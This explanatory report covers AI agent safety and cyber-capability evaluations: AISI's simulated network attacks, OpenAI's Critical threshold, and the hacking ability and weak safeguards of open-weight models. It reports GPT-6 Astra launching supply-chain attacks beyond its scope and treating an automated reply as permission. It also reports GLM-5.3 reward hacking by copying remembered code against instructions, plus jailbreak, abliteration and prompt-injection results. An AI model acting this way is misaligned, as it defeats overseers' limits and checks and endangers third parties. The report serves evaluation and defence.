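A sceptic could object that these tests inflate the danger because their designers put the hazards there. Few projects have a secret key in a file that the agent is about to upload, and few safe methods fail every single time. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads a test result as the share of real tasks that end in harm. The rate in a staged test is conditional on the hazard being present, so it has to be multiplied by how often the hazard occurs. Suppose an agent publishes the key in 30% of tests that contain one, and one real project in fifty contains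 a key. The agent would then leak a key in

0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006

or 0.6% of its uploads.

This objection applies less to ShellBench than to PropensityBench because ShellBench's tasks come from common requests. But its developers invented the 188 files and decided what could go wrong, so the 15.7% figure can't be applied directly to people's own computers either.

Staged tests also leave out things that would make the results worse. The fake key doesn't open a real account, and no real child is waiting outside the school. The test ends when the agent stops, before anyone can act on the wrong invoice or exploit the leaked password. Real deadlines put pressure on the agent and its user, and in PropensityBench pressure more than doubled the rate of harmful choices. A working computer also has many more things an agent could break than OSWorld 2.0's eight checks cover.

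Nobody knows whether these omissions outweigh the exaggeration, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Staged tests are therefore better for comparing two agents on the same hazards, or one agent before and after a new safeguard, than for predicting how much damage an agent will do in a year. A company that wants such a prediction can measure part of what is missing, for example by searching its own projects for exposed keys before it lets an agent upload those projects.

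## Simulated network attacks as a test of dangerous capability

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers stage attacks. Unlike in ordinary safety tests, the tester asks the agent to do harm by breaking into the network, then records how far it gets. Most of the results below come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI describes its ranges as networks of machines, services and weaknesses that experts have arranged into a chain. The chain begins after the attacker has gained access to the network.

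### How a range differs from a terminal benchmark

The agent needs many of the skills that Terminal-Bench measures, because it works through a command line on machines it has never seen. But a terminal task runs in one or a few containers, while a range may have twenty machines. The steps of an attack also depend on one another, like the subgoals in OSWorld-Pro, so an agent that gets stuck on one can't attempt the later ones.

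Testers usually switch off the model's safeguards, including classifiers, separate programs that detect and block requests for help with hacking. OpenAI says AISI disabled these in its range tests to measure underlying capability. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer could get the public version to do. They better indicate what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a way around its safeguards.

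AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag exercises, the type of hacking task in CyBench. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these as too simple and unrealistic, and as a poor representation of the monitoring that defenders do. The leading agents can now solve even the long exercises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in a set of isolated exercises on every attempt, though each would take an expert about eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI lifted a limit on tokens. But neither model could reliably complete an attack across a whole network.

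### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and notes that AISI used a standard agent with common security tools. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

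Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps and no complete attack. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs must have averaged

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 18 steps

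so even a typical failure got more than halfway. On a real network, an intruder who got that far could already have done serious damage.

By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower includes industrial control systems, but the April version had got stuck in the range's office network. By July, four publicly available closed models (whose developers keep the parameters private) had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports these results, along with a single success by an open-weight model.

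Success rates can rise this quickly because the chain is long. Suppose an agent completes each step with the same probability and has to stop at its first failure:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 99% | 72% |

A modest improvement at each step can take an agent from almost never finishing to finishing most of the time. The real steps differ in difficulty, though. An agent with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would average about 18 steps per run, but Mythos Preview averaged 22, so the steps that stopped it were probably concentrated late in the chain.

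The measured rates may be too low, because the agents were still making progress when they reached the token limit. But the range was also easier than many real networks, because it had no defenders or defensive software and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

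### Why three in ten may be enough

An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (pass@10) and about a six in a million chance of succeeding in all ten (pass^10). It might be good enough for a criminal who needs to get into one network, but a security company could not rely on it to carry out ten authorised tests for clients.

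The 97% figure is uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

On a real network the attempts would not be independent either, because a company that notices an intruder can change its passwords and close the way in. Suppose the company detects half of all failed attempts, and the first detection ends the attack for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to

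0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

Competent defenders could thus halve the attacker's chances without making any single attempt harder. They would help less against a criminal who tried ten companies once each, because a company that caught the agent could protect the other nine only by warning them in time.

An agent can also score zero and still be capable of the attack. An agent with a 20% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row about one time in nine. A criminal who made ten attempts with the same agent would have an 89% chance of getting in at least once.

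### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing commercially sensitive research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and security software runs on individual machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

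Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route to the target. The agent started without any login details and received only its goal, which was administrative control of the Windows machines in the research network. To pass, it had to produce the correct administrator credential, so it could not simply claim success. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI also gave agents no internet access. This prevented them from looking up answers, which was a sensible precaution because AISI had reported in July that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

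| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

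A model with a 78% success rate would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all of twelve attempts. Even at 78%, an attacker would seldom need more than two or three attempts to succeed.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it should have been. Security software was running, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but not of how well they get into one. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start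 inside it.

The absence of neglected old systems and of real users who make mistakes may have made the range harder to attack than a typical company's network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, notes that it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The range also had no cloud services, on which most companies now rely, and it is unclear whether adding them would help the attacker or the defender. AISI treats the results as a minimum, since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them.

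Haigh says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. He bases this partly on the weak security that the NCSC often encounters, so his judgement doesn't require Zero Energy to be realistic in every detail.

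The security company Irregular found clearer limits when it worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on real software and devices, again with no planted weaknesses. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The term "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences, and Zero Energy's are not the strongest.

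### Do terminal scores predict range results?

Six models have a Terminal-Bench score and a result on one of these two ranges that can be compared, at least roughly:

| Model | Terminal-Bench score | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 83% (version 2.0) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.1% (version 2.1) | The Last Ones | none complete, at most 16 steps on average |
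| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% (version 2.1) | The Last Ones | none complete, at most 16 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1% (version 2.1) | The Last Ones | none complete, 16 steps on average |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% (version 4.0) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% (version 4.0) | Zero Energy | none |

Better terminal agents seem to do better on ranges, but the evidence is thin. Only two models can be compared on Zero Energy. The newer one, GPT-6 Astra, beats GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests, but a newer model would probably beat an older one on almost any two tests of ability.

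GPT-5.5 has the best result on The Last Ones and the highest terminal score, but the other three models rank differently on the two tests. Claude Opus 4.6 got at least as far as GPT-5.3-Codex on The Last Ones, although its terminal score was nine points lower. The harness may explain part of this difference. AISI used a plain agent, while the terminal scores for these three models come from their developers' own harnesses, which help OpenAI's models most. On Terminal-Bench with the plain Terminus 2 harness, Opus 4.6 trails GPT-5.3-Codex by less than five points and beats GPT-5.4.

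The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If so, terminal scores should be a reasonable guide to whether the next generation of models will be better at attacks, though a much poorer one to whether a particular model can complete an attack. Even a model's skill at short attacks doesn't guarantee that it can. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a 94% success rate in Irregular's short network-attack exercises but never completed Zero Energy.

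GPT-6.1 Sol would be a good test case because it has the same Terminal-Bench 4.0 score as GPT-6 Astra. If it repeatedly failed Zero Energy under the same conditions, the range would be measuring something important that the terminal benchmark does not.

### Attacks that nobody requested

On a cyber range, the agent attacks because someone told it to, so the result is evidence of its ability, not of whether it would attack without being asked. AISI examined whether models would attack unasked separately in September 2026, in a simulation with GPT-6 Astra and two older OpenAI models.

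The unrequested actions were supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The targets were outside the models' assignment and existed only in the simulation. As in the range tests, AISI had switched off the classifiers.

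These percentages partly reflect ability, because they exclude failed attacks. But AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so ability doesn't fully explain the difference.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an earlier round in which AISI gave GPT-6 Astra hard security challenges and made internet access appear to be available. When AISI didn't specify whether internet use was allowed, GPT-6 Astra pursued outside attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI prohibited internet use, the model pursued them in 2 of 500 (0.4%). An explicit limit helps, but an employer can't list every action an agent should avoid. In the September tests, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack after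 AISI had told it that only certain local systems were in scope.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring agents to ask before acting is of little use unless a person reads their requests.

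The main doubt about these results is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. If it attacked only because it believed nothing was real, the 29.2% would overstate the danger. But Gooding notes that other models have taken unauthorised action after wrongly deciding that a real environment was simulated. AISI considers it possible that GPT-6 Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real organisations during its own testing.

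OpenAI, by contrast, found less misbehaviour in its newer model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes very hard hacking tasks with tempting targets placed in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

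Both sets of results can be correct, because the two tests gave the models opportunities to commit different violations. OpenAI based its hacking test on an earlier incident, after which it had strengthened its training, so the model may have learned to avoid that kind of violation in particular. AISI's test involved a different kind. The conflicting results make it hard to say whether GPT-6 Astra is generally more or less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to exceed its instructions.

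### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical, the higher one, if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels and build working attacks on them, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

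Both conditions concern ability, and neither requires a particular benchmark score. OpenAI weighed several kinds of evidence before it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026. The model scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws in a browser component. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts then checked its attacks on a browser and an operating system. According to Gooding, the browser build it first attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, but the model adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours.

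This evidence mostly concerns the condition about unknown flaws, while ranges are better suited to testing the condition about complete attacks. The Last Ones is weak evidence for that second condition, because the network was poorly defended and the route was planted. Zero Energy comes much closer to testing it, since the models received only a goal and had to devise their own methods against stronger defences. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the models' behaviour there supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. The result came three months after the first designation, so it can only have confirmed OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra.

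According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's rules require safeguards for a model rated Critical while it is still in development, and a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned protections against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model. The protections against malicious users include training the model to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI uses monitors that check the model's reasoning and behaviour and can stop a run. Gooding points out that these monitors work in parallel with the agent, so a harmful action can be complete before they intervene.

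## Open-weight agents: how far behind they are and what release changes

OpenAI's protections for GPT-6 Astra work because the model runs on servers that OpenAI controls, where the company can watch for misuse, stop a run or close an account. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up these powers over every downloaded copy. How much this matters depends on what the model can do and how long defenders have had to prepare for those abilities.

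### The gap in points

The gap between open-weight and closed agents varies a great deal between tests. Several of the results below are for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, concludes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The scores for SWE-bench Verified and PortBench are CAISI's own.

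| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalWorld | 57.5% (Kimi K2.6) | 62.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 5.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% (GLM-5.2) | 89.6% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary completion | 4.6% (best model that its designers group as open) | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 16.0 |
| OSWorld-Pro | 55.1% (best open-weight model) | 77.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 22.6 |
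| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 5.1% (GLM-5.2) | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 29.3 |
| PortBench | 41.7% (GLM-5.2) | 80.1% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 38.4 |

GLM-5.2 trails by 14 points on SWE-bench and 38 on PortBench, though both test programming. SWE-bench is public, so any developer can train on its tasks, deliberately or not. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. Familiarity with public tasks may therefore have raised GLM-5.2's SWE-bench score, but the gap on PortBench may also be wider simply because porting a whole tool is harder. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, whereas CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated test of its own.

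### From points to months

A wide gap in points can be a short gap in months, because scores rise slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between. CAISI's method shows why. It gives each model a single number for ability, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose that the leading closed models gain 400 points every eight months. An open-weight model four months behind is then 200 points lower, and its odds are smaller by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. On tasks of equal difficulty, the same four months look like this:

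| Leader's score | Score of a model four months behind | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 3 |
| 50% | 24% | 26 |
| 95% | 86% | 9 |

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The company reported that the new model scored 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and the old one 4.6%, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The 4.6% is close to the 5.1% in the table. Claude Opus 4.8, from late May, had scored 21.1% on the same version, and Claude Fable 5, from June, had scored 33.8%. By this measure, GLM-5.3 was only two or three months behind the closed models. However, Z.ai ran the test itself, and an independent run might produce a lower score.

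Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because progress is uneven. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished AISI's simulated company attack, The Last Ones, while Claude Mythos Preview finished it three times in ten in April. A model two months behind Mythos Preview would have been much less dangerous on that test, though the same gap might have made no difference when progress was slower.

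### The lag in attack skills

In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The estimated gap was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. They range from exercises for people with some technical background to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

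On The Last Ones, the gap was wider. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of 32, then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models even when it was new.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. This matters for forecasts because, if the obstacle is sustaining a long plan, ordinary progress on office and programming work would remove it.

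CAISI's estimates also vary by skill. It estimated that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model at hacking and a six-month-old one overall. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields, three months more than AISI found on its short hacking tasks.

Open-weight models were cheaper to run in AISI's tests. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help only if the model succeeds occasionally, rather than getting stuck on the same step every time.

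### Kimi K3 on the simulated network

UK AISI and CAISI next tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot had published the weights. TechInformed reports that the company later released them under a custom licence.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its nine failures must therefore have averaged

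(10 × 17 − 32) / 9 ≈ 15 steps

The average of 17 steps is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16. That model came out five months earlier, so the result fits AISI's estimate of the lag.

One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from well under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of finishing at least once. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone gives it access and directs it to attack.

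Kimi K3 did worse at building attacks on a well-maintained program. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model gets the faulty version and the repair, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 possible achievements per flaw that the model reaches, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models scored 76%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

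The Decoder suggests that distillation (training a model on another model's answers) could explain why Kimi K3 is better at general work than at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about hacking from them.

GLM-5.2 makes this explanation less convincing as a general rule. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Yet CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models at hacking than overall. If Z.ai did distil those models, the filters did not leave GLM-5.2 especially weak at hacking.

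### Why evaluators disagree about GLM-5.3

Evaluators disagree about whether GLM-5.3 is nearly level with a leading closed model or far behind. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests and comparison models they used.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym: find flaws in code and confirm them | 84.5% | 83.8% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench: achievements | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) |
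| Anthropic | ExploitBench: complete attacks | 12% of attempts | 14% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks, completed at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, on a different set) |

According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 finds flaws as well as Mythos 5 but is worse at turning them into attacks. In a timed test, it completed 105 attack-building tasks within two hours and 130 within six, compared with 181 and 247 for Mythos 5. The journalists Baptista and Chen, who report these figures, note that nobody had independently verified them.

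In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with an older model, Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance.

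The 54.4% score gives partial credit for each achievement along the way, while the 12% success rate on the same benchmark counts only complete attacks. Z.ai probably scored in the same way as AISI and CAISI, because its figure for GLM-5.2, 24.4%, matches theirs. CAISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 57.2% on the partial measure. GLM-5.3 is therefore slightly behind Mythos Preview on both measures, about four months after it.

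CAISI reached a similar estimate in September, when it called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American models. Kumari points out that some of those models were available only to vetted users. People whom OpenAI or Anthropic would refuse to vet can't use them, so for these people GLM-5.3 is less than four months behind the best closed model they can use, if it is behind at all.

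Irregular's test uses scenarios that draw on real incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. One working attack isn't enough to complete a scenario, because the model also has to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover from dead ends. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios, in which it moved between several machines, wrote and repaired its own tools and extracted the target data. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model.

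Even so, The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares the 3 of 13 with 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that leading closed models also completed 12 of 12 in another assessment. The gap is hard to compare with Anthropic's because the sets of scenarios were not identical and GPT-6 Astra is several months newer than Mythos Preview. But the pattern matches AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models on short tasks than on long attacks.

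People can supply some of the planning that a model lacks. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a researcher spent less than an hour over a day guiding GLM-5.3. The model found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two publicly known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees. Because these researchers knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising lead, the experiments show how much time an expert can save but not how far a beginner would get.

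### Right answers from memory

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Reviewers, with help from an agent, examined successful runs and found that the model had drawn on its memory of the original code in about 80% of them. This memory sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion it had already reached.

The instructions didn't forbid this, but it affects what the score means. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by spotting the difference. That method fails on a flaw nobody knows about, because the remembered copy contains the same flaw. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using what it remembers. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models. The previously unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's experiment are better evidence that GLM-5.3 can discover new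 flaws.

In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking because the model produced the expected answer by breaking a rule that the test depended on.

A model may have difficulty distinguishing what it remembers from what it has worked out, so the breach may not have been deliberate, but that hardly matters to an employer. If a company forbids an agent to copy code the company has no licence to use, a test that checks only whether the resulting program works would miss a violation. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its results.

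### What the models refuse

GLM-5.2's safeguards respond mainly to whether a request looks malicious. The model refused most of the 30 requests in which CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and still refused most when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's training. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building real attacks without mentioning a victim.

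Other evaluators also saw few refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any task in the joint evaluation, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but complied after a few repeat attempts.

A security tester and a criminal may need the same attack on the same browser, so a model that refused all such tasks would be useless to the tester. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by requiring organisations to register before using their most capable models for such work. A developer can't impose that requirement on people who have downloaded a model's weights.

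Fasano and colleagues tested how easily a determined user could get past GLM-5.3's refusals. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but it cooperated 64% of the time when the researchers presented the request differently, and 92% of the time when they added a second simple technique. A version whose parameters they had edited cooperated every time. None of the techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. The finding that GLM-5.3's refusals are weak is easier to trust, because Irregular saw no refusals.

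### Hijacking

A model can readily help a malicious user and still resist prompt injections from strangers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as an office assistant with simulated email, calendar entries and documents, and hid instructions in them. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded.

CAISI then used software that generates new attacks and adapts them to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the American closed models. The adaptive test is more realistic than one that uses published attacks, since Z.ai could have trained its model against those.

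A different set of hijacking tests from May 2026 gives actual rates for older models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)* lists how often each model followed instructions planted in local documents, over 50 cases:

| Model | Weights | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | open | 50% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | closed | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 12% |
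| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 0% |

The open-weight Kimi K2.5 resisted hijacking better than two of the three closed models, and with 50 cases each, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Being open-weight evidently doesn't by itself make a model easy to hijack.

Older results look worse. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 tried to send a user's login codes to an attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow planted instructions. These figures describe models more than a year old. They also compare Chinese with American models more than open with closed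 ones, since the American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Open weights help an attacker prepare. Someone who wants to hijack a company's GLM-5.2 agent can download the same model and secretly test thousands of planted instructions on it before sending the company any email. If the attacker finds one that works, Z.ai can publish a better version, but every company that runs its own copy has to install it.

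### What a developer cannot undo

AISI calls the risk of misuse after release "persistent and irreversible", because the developer can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or ban a user. Anyone who runs a copy can also leave out the classifiers that protect a closed model.

Refusal training remains in the released weights, but users can reverse it. Anthropic's researchers edited GLM-5.3 using abliteration, which weakens refusals by altering the model's parameters. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%. The edited model did about as well as before on general science. Other people published their own edited versions within days of the release, so users who can't edit a model themselves can download one.

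Running a large model still takes powerful hardware. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists software for running the model locally, but even the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, these fill about 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with specialised chips. Many attackers would have to rent such servers, and the provider can close their accounts, though it may not know what they are doing. Governments and well-funded criminal groups can buy their own servers.

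A model's ability can also improve after release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 from 4.6% to 28.3% through further training with more tasks, simulated environments and computing power. Others can also train a published model further, though most lack Z.ai's data and staff. *Tmax*, the report on training small models for terminal work, describes the same kind of specialised training on a much smaller scale.

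A better harness, such as Alibaba's, is even cheaper because it requires no training. If someone later finds a way to make a closed model more dangerous, its developer can add safeguards or restrict access, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to make those decisions before release, without knowing what others will build.

AISI says its own tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get the best out of them.

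### What open weights make possible

A hospital or bank that can't send its records to an outside company can run an agent on its own servers with an open-weight model, without sending data back to the developer. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the example of security teams whose logs and vulnerability reports can't easily leave their systems. These teams then have to manage access, keep records and test for attacks themselves, which a provider would otherwise partly do for them.

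A downloaded model also stays the same until the company using it decides to switch. The developer of a closed model can change or retire it, and a company's earlier tests of an agent built on that model may then no longer apply.

Defenders have used these models. Axios reported in June that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for such work. The Decoder reports that the AI company Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026.

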